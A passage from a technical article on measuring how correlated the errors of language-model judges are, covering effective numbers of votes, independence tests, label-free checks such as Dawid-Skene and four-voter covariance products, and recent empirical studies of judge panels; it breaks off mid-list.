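Average phi does not show how the correlations are distributed across pairs of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* therefore also reports n/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise correlations. This eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the standardised errors can have if the squared weights sum to one. When all the correlations are equal, λ is 1 + (n − 1)r and the two versions agree. Otherwise the eigenvalue version can be lower but never higher. For five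 identical models and four independent ones, the version based on average phi gives 2.8 and the eigenvalue version gives 1.8. Both are too low, because the panel has five distinct votes, which one could recover by giving the five copies one vote between them.

As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, the effective number describes the variance of the average standardised error. It gives the variance of the share of models that are wrong only if all models' errors have the same variance. It does not by itself give the accuracy of a majority vote. The four very large panels compared earlier all have an effective number of seven, since their members are right 70% of the time and have a pairwise correlation of about 0.14. A majority of seven independent voters with the same accuracy would be right 87% of the time, but the majorities of those panels are right 70%, 86%,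 96% and 100% of the time.

Real panels with similar effective numbers of votes can differ in how much they improve on their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes for a panel of 21 judge configurations that outperformed each of its members, while the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, with about 2.2, hardly improved on its best judge. The effective number also doesn't show how convincing a particular pattern of votes is. The strength of a unanimous vote depends on how often the whole panel is right together and how often it is wrong together, and average phi does not determine either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) nevertheless treats the unanimous vote of ten judges with an effective number of 3.51 as 3.51 judges' worth of evidence.

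Predicting a panel's accuracy requires a model of the joint distribution of its members' votes. Li and Hai estimated a full matrix of latent correlations for each true answer from half of their items, then used these matrices to predict the expected loss from a panel's errors on the other half. The predictions had an R² of 0.967, compared with 0.906 when they reduced each matrix to a single shared factor and 0.840 when they assumed independence. Their normal model, including whatever dependence it implies among three or more panel members, evidently captured most of what determined the loss on those tasks.

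Total correlation covers dependence of every order without assuming a particular model. For items with the same true answer, it is the average logarithm of the ratio between the actual probability of a vote pattern and its probability under the factorisation:

TC = Σ P(v₁, …, vₙ) × log[P(v₁, …, vₙ)/(P(v₁) × … × P(vₙ))].

Total correlation is zero only if the votes are independent. Multiplying its estimate by twice the number of items gives a likelihood-ratio test statistic. For each true answer, a full description of the votes needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers and the factorisation needs n, so in large samples the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2ⁿ − n − 1 degrees of freedom. For A and B, total correlation is 0.083 in natural-log units, so the statistic is 2 × 200 × 0.083 = 33.3 with one degree of freedom, close to the 37.5 from the first test.

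Unlike phi, total correlation detects dependence among three voters who are independent in every pair. In the example where all three are right on 28% of items, exactly two on 63% and none on 9%, every phi is zero but total correlation is 0.28. With 200 items in those proportions, the statistic would be 110 with four degrees of freedom, well above the 9.5 needed to reject independence at the 5% level. But total correlation doesn't show whether the dependence is harmful. In this example it helps, since the majority is right 91% of the time, compared with 78% for equally accurate independent voters.

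Estimating total correlation also requires many items. With nine models, the test of independence has 502 degrees of freedom for each true answer. With 200 items, most vote patterns never occur, the estimate is well above zero even for independent models, and the chi-squared approximation breaks down. One can still simulate independent votes with the same error rates many times and count how often their total correlation is at least as large as the observed one.

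### The independence baseline

To find out how much accuracy a panel loses, one can compare its actual majority vote with that of simulated independent voters. Let a third model, C, catch 70% of the 200 faults. If A, B and C were independent, their majority would catch a fault with probability

0.8 × 0.75 + (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) × 0.7 = 0.845.

The first term covers faults that both A and B catch, and the second covers those on which they split and C decides. The sum is 169 faults. If the actual majority catches 158, dependence has reduced the number of faults the panel catches by 11, or 5.5 percentage points.

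For larger panels, simulation is easier. Each run draws every model's vote on each item at random, using that model's error rate for the item's true answer, and then takes the majority. Repeating this thousands of times also shows how much the result varies by chance. In 95% of runs, three independent models with these rates would catch between about 159 and 179 of the 200 faults, so 158 is only just outside the range. The pairwise test of A and B gave a much clearer result, because joint errors show dependence more directly than the majority's accuracy does.

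Kohli's simulation used separate confusion matrices for three bands of difficulty, based on how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item. Because the matrices come from the same items as the comparison, Kohli used split halves to check that overfitting did not produce the gap in accuracy. That gap measures only the accuracy lost to dependence that the bands do not capture. A simulation with one error rate for each true answer would measure the loss from all dependence, including dependence due to difficulty.

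### What controlling for difficulty changes

A and B may both miss many of the same faults only because some faults are hard to find. The split below is consistent with the original table.

| Faulty programs | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 easier | 10 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 harder | 30 | 35 | 23 | 21 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 25 | 22 |

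We would expect 10 joint misses if the votes were independent given the truth alone, and 22 if they were independent given both the truth and the difficulty. Difficulty therefore accounts for 12 of the 15 extra joint misses.

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the remaining three. It shuffles A's misses among the easier programs and separately among the harder ones, does the same for B, and counts the joint misses. This breaks any link between the models within a group but keeps each model's error rate there. In about 9% of shuffles, both models are wrong on 25 or more programs. The evidence for dependence beyond what difficulty explains is therefore weak, although the evidence for dependence given the truth was overwhelming.

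For a whole panel, one shuffles every model's errors in this way and recalculates the average phi. Kohli's test shuffled errors within difficulty bands. The shuffled errors had an average phi of 0.06 because of those bands, and none of 10,000 shuffles reached the observed 0.39. The test did not also shuffle within true labels, so some of the excess could have come from labels that are harder for every judge. A separate calculation for each true label still found only about two effective votes.

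Conditioning on the truth alone is the right way to measure how reliable a panel is, because 25 joint misses harm a majority vote equally whether they come from difficult items or from something else. Controlling for difficulty as well helps to find out why the models fail together, and whether a particular pair shares a weakness that other models lack. It also matters for a system that can recognise hard items before it votes and handle them separately.

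The share of the accuracy gap that difficulty explains depends on how one measures difficulty. Human disagreement doesn't depend on the models' votes, but people and models may find different items hard. Sorting items into broad bands also leaves differences in difficulty within each band. When Kohli used ten bands instead of three, the explained share on the main dataset rose from 6.8% to 13.5%.

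To compare a pair of models, Kuai and colleagues measure each item's difficulty by the share of the other models that fail on it. They then estimate each model's failure rate at each level of difficulty and compare the pair's joint failures with the product of the two rates. Their index gives more weight to easy items because, they argue, it is more surprising when two capable models both fail on them. The index is therefore better suited to finding shared blind spots than to estimating how many errors a panel will make.

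A third approach, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty d and a discrimination a. The probability of a right answer is Φ(aθ + d), so a higher d means an easier item. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, fitted an item response model to two large collections of language-model answers and measured the correlation that remained. Allowing items to differ in difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

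But the models determine these difficulties. If all of them share a weakness, the items it affects appear hard. When Jo and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no remaining correlation. Correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added models from other developers, because these succeeded on some items where OpenAI's models failed. The same happened with random forests, a type of classifier that averages many decision trees, when other kinds of classifier were added.

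Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough description of the items can explain away any dependence. For example, if an analyst treats every pattern of votes as its own type of item, every vote within a type is certain, so the votes are trivially independent. Jo and colleagues conclude that analysts should decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of variation count as expected, and then report whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

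Imprecise estimates of difficulty have the opposite effect, because some of the true difficulty remains in the errors and makes them look dependent. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) deals with a similar problem for the criteria in a grading rubric, using a check that also works for voters. It simulates verdicts that are exactly independent given the quality of the response, runs them through the same estimation, and flags a pair of criteria only if its remaining correlation is stronger than in 95% of the simulated cases.

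### Mistakes that create or hide dependence

Pooling items with different true answers produces a number that may describe neither group. Suppose the test includes 800 sound programs as well as the 200 faulty ones, and A and B each raise 40 false alarms, two of them on the same programs, as expected under independence. Phi is 0.43 for the faulty programs and 0 for the sound ones. For the pooled errors, it is 0.26. For the pooled votes, it is 0.63, mostly because both models tend to flag faulty programs and pass sound ones.

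If the models make few errors, one item can decide the result. When two models each miss four of 200 faults, phi is −0.02 if they share no misses and 0.23 if they share one. The chi-squared statistic in the second case is 11, which looks highly significant, but independent models would share at least one miss 8% of the time. The test's approximation is unreliable when the expected count in a cell is below about five, and here it is 0.08. An exact test or a simulation avoids this error but can't make up for a small sample. At these error rates, it would take 12,500 faults to expect five shared misses if the models were independent.

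Even when the models make many errors, an estimate of their dependence needs a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues repeatedly resample the test items with replacement, recalculate error consistency for each sample, and take the middle 95% of the results. For A and B, the interval would run from roughly 0.28 to 0.58. They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Strong models will often exceed 90% on ordinary tasks, so measuring their dependence requires harder items or many more of them.

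Each draw should take an item with all of its votes, because votes on the same item are not separate observations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares two tests on 100 pairs of responses that ten judges assessed. One test treats the 1,000 votes as independent, and the other counts each pair once. Such tests can lead to different conclusions from the same votes.

Wrong reference labels can make independent models look dependent. Suppose two models each err on 10% of yes/no items, independently of each other, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random. When the label is wrong, both models usually give the right answer and the test marks both wrong. Each model then appears to err on 14% of items, and both on 5% rather than the 2% that independence predicts, which makes phi 0.25. Labels can also hide dependence if a similar model produced them, because the test then marks shared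 mistakes as right. For this reason Kohli avoided a newer benchmark whose labels came partly from language models. Having an expert recheck the items that all models got wrong is a precaution that takes little work, since bad labels will be concentrated there.

The choice of items matters just as much. Test developers often remove items that existing models already solve. Dropping the 135 programs whose faults both A and B catch would change phi from 0.433 to −0.433, because the same two models are never both right on any of the remaining 65. A test that mixes very easy and very hard items gives a higher phi than one of uniform difficulty. A measurement therefore applies only to items selected in the same way as the test set, however narrow its interval.

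Testing many pairs produces false alarms. Nine models form 36 pairs, so two true answers require 72 tests, and at the 5% level three or four would appear significant even if all the votes were independent. Kuai and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/m. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant, which limits the expected share of false alarms among them to 5% under suitable conditions. If the only question is whether the panel as a whole is dependent, a single permutation test of the average phi for each true answer avoids most of the problem.

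## Can dependence be detected without the right answers?

Votes alone can reveal some kinds of dependence, because independence given the truth limits the vote patterns that a panel can produce, even if nobody knows the truth of any item. If yes/no votes satisfy the factorisation, each pattern has the overall probability

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = π × P(v₁ | Y = 1) × … × P(vₙ | Y = 1) + (1 − π) × P(v₁ | Y = 0) × … × P(vₙ | Y = 0).

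With n voters, there are 2n + 1 unknowns, namely the share π of true claims and each voter's sensitivity and specificity. The votes provide 2ⁿ − 1 free frequencies.

| Voters | Free frequencies | Unknowns | Constraints left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | none |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 511 | 19 | 492 |

With two voters, many different error rates fit the same votes. With three, the equations for the error rates usually have a solution whether or not the votes are independent given the truth, so finding one does not test that assumption unless the solution is impossible, such as a sensitivity of 120%. With four, votes that are independent given the truth must satisfy six constraints, so a violation shows that they are dependent.

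### Estimating error rates under independence

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. For a panel of models, the method works as follows:

1. Give each item a provisional probability for each possible answer, for example by treating the majority's answer as true.
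2. Estimate how common each answer is and how often each voter gives each vote when that answer is true, weighting the items by their provisional probabilities.
3. Use these estimates in the factorised rule to recalculate each item's probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three voters are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of claims, and each is equally accurate on true and false claims. Half the claims are true, and the votes are independent given the truth. If we treat the majority as the truth, the voters appear to be right on 89%, 85% and 77%. The weakest voter's accuracy is overestimated the most, because its own vote helps to decide the majority. If we use these estimates to calculate how likely each claim is to be true, and then re-estimate the accuracies from those probabilities, we get 88%, 82% and 72%. Further rounds approach the correct figures.

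Each round of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", increases the likelihood of the observed votes. But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that it often stops at a local maximum, where small changes no longer help although a better solution exists elsewhere. Exchanging true and false in any solution, so that good voters become bad ones, also gives a second solution that fits the votes equally well. Choosing between the two requires an assumption, such as that most voters are better than chance.

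The procedure also returns error rates when votes are dependent, without warning. With four or more voters, one can compare the frequencies of vote patterns predicted by the fitted model with the observed frequencies. In a large panel, most patterns are rare, so it is easier to start with the covariances between votes.

### A check on four voters

If votes are independent given the truth, two voters' votes covary only because both respond to the truth. With αᵢ and βᵢ again standing for voter i's sensitivity and specificity, let dᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢ − 1, which is how much more often the voter says "yes" to true claims than to false ones. The covariance between the votes of i and j is then

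qᵢⱼ = π(1 − π) × dᵢ × dⱼ.

This is the formula for two voters from the first section, with different error rates allowed. Parisi and colleagues prove it and note that the off-diagonal entries of the covariance table match those of a rank-one matrix, in which every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The leading eigenvector of that matrix recovers these numbers up to scale. Sorting the voters by these numbers ranks them by the average of their sensitivity and specificity. Parisi and colleagues found that the numbers were a better starting point for Dawid and Skene's procedure than the majority vote.

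For four voters, multiplying the covariances in pairs uses each d exactly once:

q₁₂q₃₄ = q₁₃q₂₄ = q₁₄q₂₃ = π²(1 − π)² × d₁d₂d₃d₄.

The three products must be equal, and one can check them without knowing anything about the truth.

Suppose half the claims are true, and voters 1 to 4 are right on 90%, 80%, 75% and 70% of both the true and the false claims. Then their values of d are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If a common cause affects voters 3 and 4 and raises their covariance given the truth from zero to 0.04 (a phi of about 0.2), only q₃₄ changes.

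| | Independent votes | Voters 3 and 4 dependent |
|---|---|---|
| q₁₂ × q₃₄ | 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.0060 | 0.12 × 0.09 = 0.0108 |
| q₁₃ × q₂₄ | 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.0060 | 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.0060 |
| q₁₄ × q₂₃ | 0.08 × 0.075 = 0.0060 | 0.08 × 0.075 = 0.0060 |

With 1,000 items, each estimated covariance has a standard error of roughly 0.008, so the check would usually detect an excess of 0.04 but not one of 0.01. The odd product also doesn't show whether the dependent pair is voters 1 and 2 or voters 3 and 4. Adding a fifth voter who is independent of the rest can identify the pair. If it is voters 3 and 4, the check fails for voters 1, 3, 4 and 5 and passes for voters 1, 2, 3 and 5.

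Equality of the three products accounts for two of the six constraints. Three more concern triples of votes, and the last concerns all four votes. Under the factorisation, the average product of three voters' deviations from their mean votes is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × dᵢdⱼdₖ, which again has one factor per voter. This quantity is useful even when independence is not in doubt, because covariances alone cannot separate the share of true claims from the voters' accuracy. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows that averages, covariances and triple products together determine every unknown, except that swapping true and false would fit equally well.

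### Voters in groups

A panel with several models from each of a few developers may contain many dependent pairs. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the voters form unknown groups. Each group has a hidden opinion on every item, which depends on the truth, and its members vote independently given that opinion. For example, a group might be three models that read the same document, and its hidden opinion might be what the document implies.

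Two voters in the same group covary because they follow the same opinion, while voters in different groups covary only because their groups' opinions both track the truth. Each covariance is again a product of one factor per voter, but a voter's factor is different for the two kinds of pair. The covariance matrix therefore combines two rank-one matrices, one for pairs within groups and one for pairs between groups.

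Finding the grouping that fits best is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large panel. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* instead gives each pair of voters a score that measures how badly equalities like those for voters 1 to 4 fail when the pair is combined with other voters. When there are many groups and the two voters belong to different ones, most of these combinations draw on four separate groups and satisfy the equality. Combinations that include two voters from the same group violate it far more often, so high scores show which voters belong together.

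### Solving every trio

Another approach is to solve the equations for each trio among four voters and see whether the solutions agree. With the dependent voters 3 and 4, the trios give these accuracies:

| Voter | Actual | Trio 1, 2, 3 | Trio 1, 2, 4 | Trio 1, 3, 4 | Trio 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% | – |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | – | 72% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | – | 84% | 84% |
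| 4 | 70% | – | 70% | 77% | 77% |

Accuracy estimates from the trios that include both dependent voters contradict those from the other trios. They are too high for the dependent voters, whose agreement looks like evidence of accuracy, and too low for the third voter. In the trio of voters 1, 3 and 4, the best voter appears less accurate than voter 3.

In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020), Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues conjecture that if the estimates from all four trios agree, the voters' errors are uncorrelated. They tried this on three public datasets, each time training four classifiers that shared no input features. On the synthetic dataset twonorm, the classifiers' errors were almost uncorrelated, and the trios' estimates agreed to within about one percentage point. On spambase, a collection of emails, the average covariance of errors was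 0.006 for one true label and 0.067 for the other (the maximum is 0.25). The trios gave good estimates for the first label and inconsistent ones for the second. On a dataset of mushrooms, the estimates were noisy for both labels. These were the runs that came closest to independence, so they illustrate the method but do not show how often it works.

The conjecture needs at least one exception. If four voters are equally accurate and every pair and every trio is equally correlated, all trios produce the same frequencies and so the same solution. Take the earlier voters who are right with probability 0.9 on 80% of items and 0.3 on the rest, and suppose half the claims are true. Every covariance between their votes is 0.136, so the three products are also equal. Each trio implies an accuracy of about 87%, when it is actually 78%. Only the four-way frequencies reveal the dependence. Four such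 voters split two against two on 9.2% of items, compared with 7.8% for independent voters with 87% accuracy. Even a test that assumed the voters were interchangeable would need about 2,400 items to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

A trio's solution can also be impossible in itself, because it contains complex numbers or probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) discarded such trios in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, but the remaining trios could still be correlated. A further filter, meant to pick out the trios nearest to independence, gave results that the paper describes as "suggestive but not conclusive". The estimates are also very sensitive to correlation when a voter says "yes" almost equally often to true and false claims, since its covariances with other voters are then close to zero.

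An irrational solution can, in principle, reveal dependence. The share of true claims in a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, so if the solution for that share contains an unresolved square root, the errors in that test were not exactly uncorrelated. But even independent voters' errors will be slightly correlated in almost any finite sample, so this check would flag nearly every panel. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that its practical use is limited.

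Even small correlations can distort the estimates. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) ran 4,000 tests. In each, small neural networks classified 20,000 people from US census records as employed or not. The networks had learned from separate records and separate features to keep their errors nearly independent. In the test reported in detail, 10% of the people were not employed. The solution for a trio of networks estimated this share at 8.9%, while counting majority votes gave 17.9%. No pair of networks had a phi above 0.04 for either true answer, but the solution still put one network's accuracy on people without jobs at 75% when it was 69%.

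Using the estimates to choose the more probable answer for each vote pattern would have mislabelled 8.6% of the people, compared with 15% for the majority vote. The majority vote was a weak baseline, since labelling everyone as employed would have mislabelled only 10%. A company that buys access to already trained language models cannot separate their training data in this way, so its estimates will probably have larger errors.

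### Diagnostic tests without a gold standard

Medical statisticians face the same problem when no test shows for certain who is ill. With two tests, there are three frequencies and five unknowns. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter solved this by giving both tests to two populations with different disease rates. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, there are six frequencies and six unknowns (the two disease rates and four error rates), so one can solve for all of them.

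The method assumes that the tests are independent given the disease, but two antibody tests may both miss recent infections because the patient has not yet produced enough antibodies. In 1985 Pamela Vacek showed that ignoring such dependence makes the tests look more accurate than they are.

Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their results have a correlation of 0.25 among the ill and among the healthy. The disease affects 50% of one population and 20% of another. Hui and Walter's equations then give a sensitivity and specificity of 86% for both tests and a prevalence of 25% in the second population. The equations fit the data perfectly, so there is no sign of a mistake.

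A third population seems to help, since there are then nine frequencies and seven unknowns. But the extra constraints only test whether the error rates are the same everywhere. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two tests' values of d, and let c₁ and c₀ be the covariance of their results among the ill and among the healthy. In a population where a share π is ill, the overall covariance is

π(1 − π)d₁d₂ + πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀.

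Under independence, this is a quadratic in π that equals zero at 0 and 1. Positive dependence moves the zeros outward, but the curve is still a quadratic with the same leading coefficient. Rescaling π to put the zeros back at 0 and 1 therefore gives an independent model that fits every population equally well. The rescaling raises the apparent sensitivity and specificity, which is the bias Vacek described. Dependence can be detected only if the rescaled rates exceed 100%.

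The company with medical claims therefore cannot tell whether two models' errors are dependent by comparing the models on drug labels and on case reports. If the models are less accurate on case reports, the method's other assumption fails too.

### Too few split votes

Dependent voters tend to agree more often than their error rates imply. Sasahara and colleagues call a vote split if there are at least two votes on each side. For K independent voters who are each right with probability p, with q = 1 − p, the probability of a split is

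1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of at most one right vote and at most one wrong vote. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time split on about 61% of questions, even though their majority is almost never wrong. If a real panel with the same accuracy split on only 30% of questions, its members would probably share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a dissent deficit.

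They used the one-factor normal model to simulate panels of 14 voters, each 70% accurate. Panels split on 95% of items when the voters were independent, 82.5% at a latent correlation of 0.2, and 63% at 0.5. The 63% rate is what between six and seven independent voters would produce. They have not tested the method on real panels.

If voters split less often than independence predicts, that alone does not show what they share. Suppose the twenty advisers are always right on half of the questions and right 80% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 90%, and they vote independently given the question, but they split on only 47% of questions. The whole shortfall comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and controlling for those usually requires labels. Differences in accuracy between advisers also change the expected share of split votes, which one can calculate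 exactly if each adviser's accuracy is known.

Positive correlation can also make even splits more common. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, four advisers are all right on 50% of items, split two against two on 40% and are all wrong on 10%. Each is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two is about 0.37. Equally accurate but independent advisers would split evenly on only 26% of items. A rate of even splits clearly above or below the rate expected under independence is therefore evidence of dependence.

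The value of p has to come from a source other than the votes, such as labelled items or a published benchmark. For example, the four voters with easy and hard items split on 9.2% of items, about half the 17.7% expected under independence at their actual accuracy of 78%. If we estimated their accuracy from the votes by assuming independence, we would get 87% and expect splits on only 7.8% of items, so the observed 9.2% would look like a small surplus. This happens because dependence makes the voters look more accurate than they are, and more accurate voters should split less often.

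### What votes cannot reveal

Votes alone can't distinguish an error that all voters share from the truth. Suppose the medical literature is right about 85% of claims, and each of nine models agrees with it 90% of the time, independently of the others and equally often whether the literature is right or wrong. The votes are then independent given the literature's position, so they satisfy every constraint, and Dawid and Skene's procedure reports an accuracy of 90%. That figure is the models' rate of agreement with the literature. Their actual accuracy is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%, and the phi between their errors is about 0.48.

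Parisi and colleagues study a related case in which some voters, called a cartel, aim at an answer other than the truth. If the other voters aim at the truth, the covariances form a rank-two matrix, and the cartel can be detected. If every voter belongs to the cartel, its target replaces the truth in the formula and the rank falls back to one. Shared errors can therefore be detected from the covariances only if some voters don't share them.

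Even when votes show dependence, they may not show how much. If 25 of the voters in the example with easy and hard items vote on each claim, the number of "yes" votes clusters around 2.5, 7.5, 17.5 and 22.5. Independence given the truth allows only two clusters, one for true claims and one for false ones, so something besides the truth must influence the votes. In the original example, most voters get the hard items wrong, so the claims around 17.5 are false and those around 7.5 are true. But the votes would be identical if the claims around 17.5 were true and those around 7.5 were false.

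| | Most voters wrong on hard items | Most voters right on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard items | 30% | 70% |
| Average accuracy | 78% | 86% |
| Phi between voters' errors | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of a very large majority | 80% | 100% |

No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these two cases. More flexible models have the same difficulty. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning*, Shaham, Cheng and colleagues (2016) prove that Dawid and Skene's model is equivalent to a simple neural network with one hidden node representing the truth. Further hidden nodes can represent other common causes, but someone still has to decide which node represents the truth.

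Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, test whether all the models could be better than chance on both true and false claims, without making assumptions about dependence. For every possible number of true claims, they check whether each model could meet that standard given its total of "yes" votes. If one model says "yes" to 80% of claims and another to 20%, the first can meet the standard only if more than 60% of the claims are true, and the second only if fewer than 40% are, so at least one must fail. The same is true whenever two models' "yes" rates differ by 50 percentage points or more. But the test does not detect a failure if all the models fail in the same way.

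### What a few labels add

With a small labelled sample, the company can settle questions that it can't settle from the votes alone, especially if it chooses which vote patterns to check. In the two cases with 25 voters, it should look up the answers to some claims on which the panel split 18 to 7. The majority is right on about 14% of these claims if most voters get hard items wrong, and on nearly all of them in the other case. If the company checks three of these claims at random, the majority is more than 300 times as likely to be right on all three in the second case as in the first.

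Labelling some unanimous votes is also useful. For the nine models that read the same retrieved document, 3.7% of unanimous answers are wrong, so checking 80 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. A single mistake would discredit the factorised formula's error rate of one in 1.6 million. If 300 checks found no mistakes, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unanimous answers are wrong, but it would need millions of checks to confirm the formula's figure.

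## How dependent are the votes of current language models?

The votes of different language models depend strongly on each other, even when the models come from different developers. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this dependence using different models, items and metrics. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives the most direct figure. Its nine models, from seven developers, together had between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on four sets of items.

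| Study | Models and their release dates | Items | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Over 350, up to about the end of 2024 | Two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, and a résumé-rating task | Two models that both err give the same wrong answer 42% or 60% of the time |
| Goel and colleagues | 130, up to about the end of 2024 | Two multiple-choice benchmarks | More accurate models make more similar mistakes |
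| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9, from 2024 and 2025 | Four sets of 1,000 | Average phi of 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Li and Hai | 28, from 2023 to mid-2026 | 1,557 yes/no items in four tasks | Average latent correlation near 0.6 between open-weight model families |
| Kuai and colleagues | 18, from 2023 to early 2026 | 1,000 multiple-choice questions | Some pairs share more errors than difficulty explains |

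### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues took their questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which Stanford University runs, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate.

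Independent models could produce averages like these if some wrong options are chosen more often than others, as in the earlier example where wrong answers coincide 54% of the time. With nine wrong options, one that attracts about 64% of wrong answers is enough to make them coincide 42% of the time. So the averages show that models tend to choose the same wrong options, which is bad for a plurality vote, but they don't show that any two models share a particular flaw.

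Some pairs of models almost always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which builds on the other, did so on 97% of the Helm questions that both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of all the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between these two models. A panel that included both would, in effect, have counted the same vote twice.

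In the résumé task, 20 models rated how well applicants fitted various jobs. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and calculated how strongly these differences correlated between models. For models of average accuracy from different companies, their regression gives a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the dependence, because any error in the human rating enters both models' differences. If two models and a person each reported the true fit plus an independent random error with the same variance, the models' differences from the person would still have a correlation of 0.5.

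Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview at any firm. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% would have got no interview. But the gap between 20% and 0.3% does not measure dependence given the truth, because some applicants are a poor fit, and even models with independent errors would agree in rejecting them.

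### A panel of nine judges

The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In MNLI and SNLI, the models classified one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more likely of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two responses to a prompt.

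| Items | Average phi | Effective votes | Majority right | Independence baseline | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The majority fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the baseline, and on three of the four sets it was less accurate than the best judge. A company without labels could not have used the best judge instead, because it would not have known which one that was. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the majority slightly more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were highly correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

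All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of those 51 items, all nine also chose the same wrong label. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, so about 9% of its unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges were independent, that figure would be about 0.02%.

The phi of 0.391 pools items with different true labels, but the pooling did not create the dependence. When Kohli calculated phi separately for each true label, the average was 0.47 for "entailment", 0.34 for "neutral" and 0.48 for "contradiction". The pooled figure stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature to 0.5.

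For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provide 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The MNLI figure corresponds to a phi of only about 0.08. But the reference label is whatever most of the 100 human annotators chose. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their answer becomes the reference label, and the minority who read it correctly are counted as wrong. People therefore look more independent than they would against a reference that didn't come from people.

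Kohli also concludes that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes. This figure is 1/0.391, the limit of the effective number as a panel grows, and it applies only if every added judge is as correlated with the others as these nine are on average. Adding two judges whose errors were uncorrelated with any other judge's would lower the average phi to 0.26 and raise the effective number to 3.1. Data from one panel cannot rule out such judges. The correlations within this panel already range from 0.16 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

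### Comparing phi with latent correlations

Li and Hai asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks:

- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence that supports or refutes it
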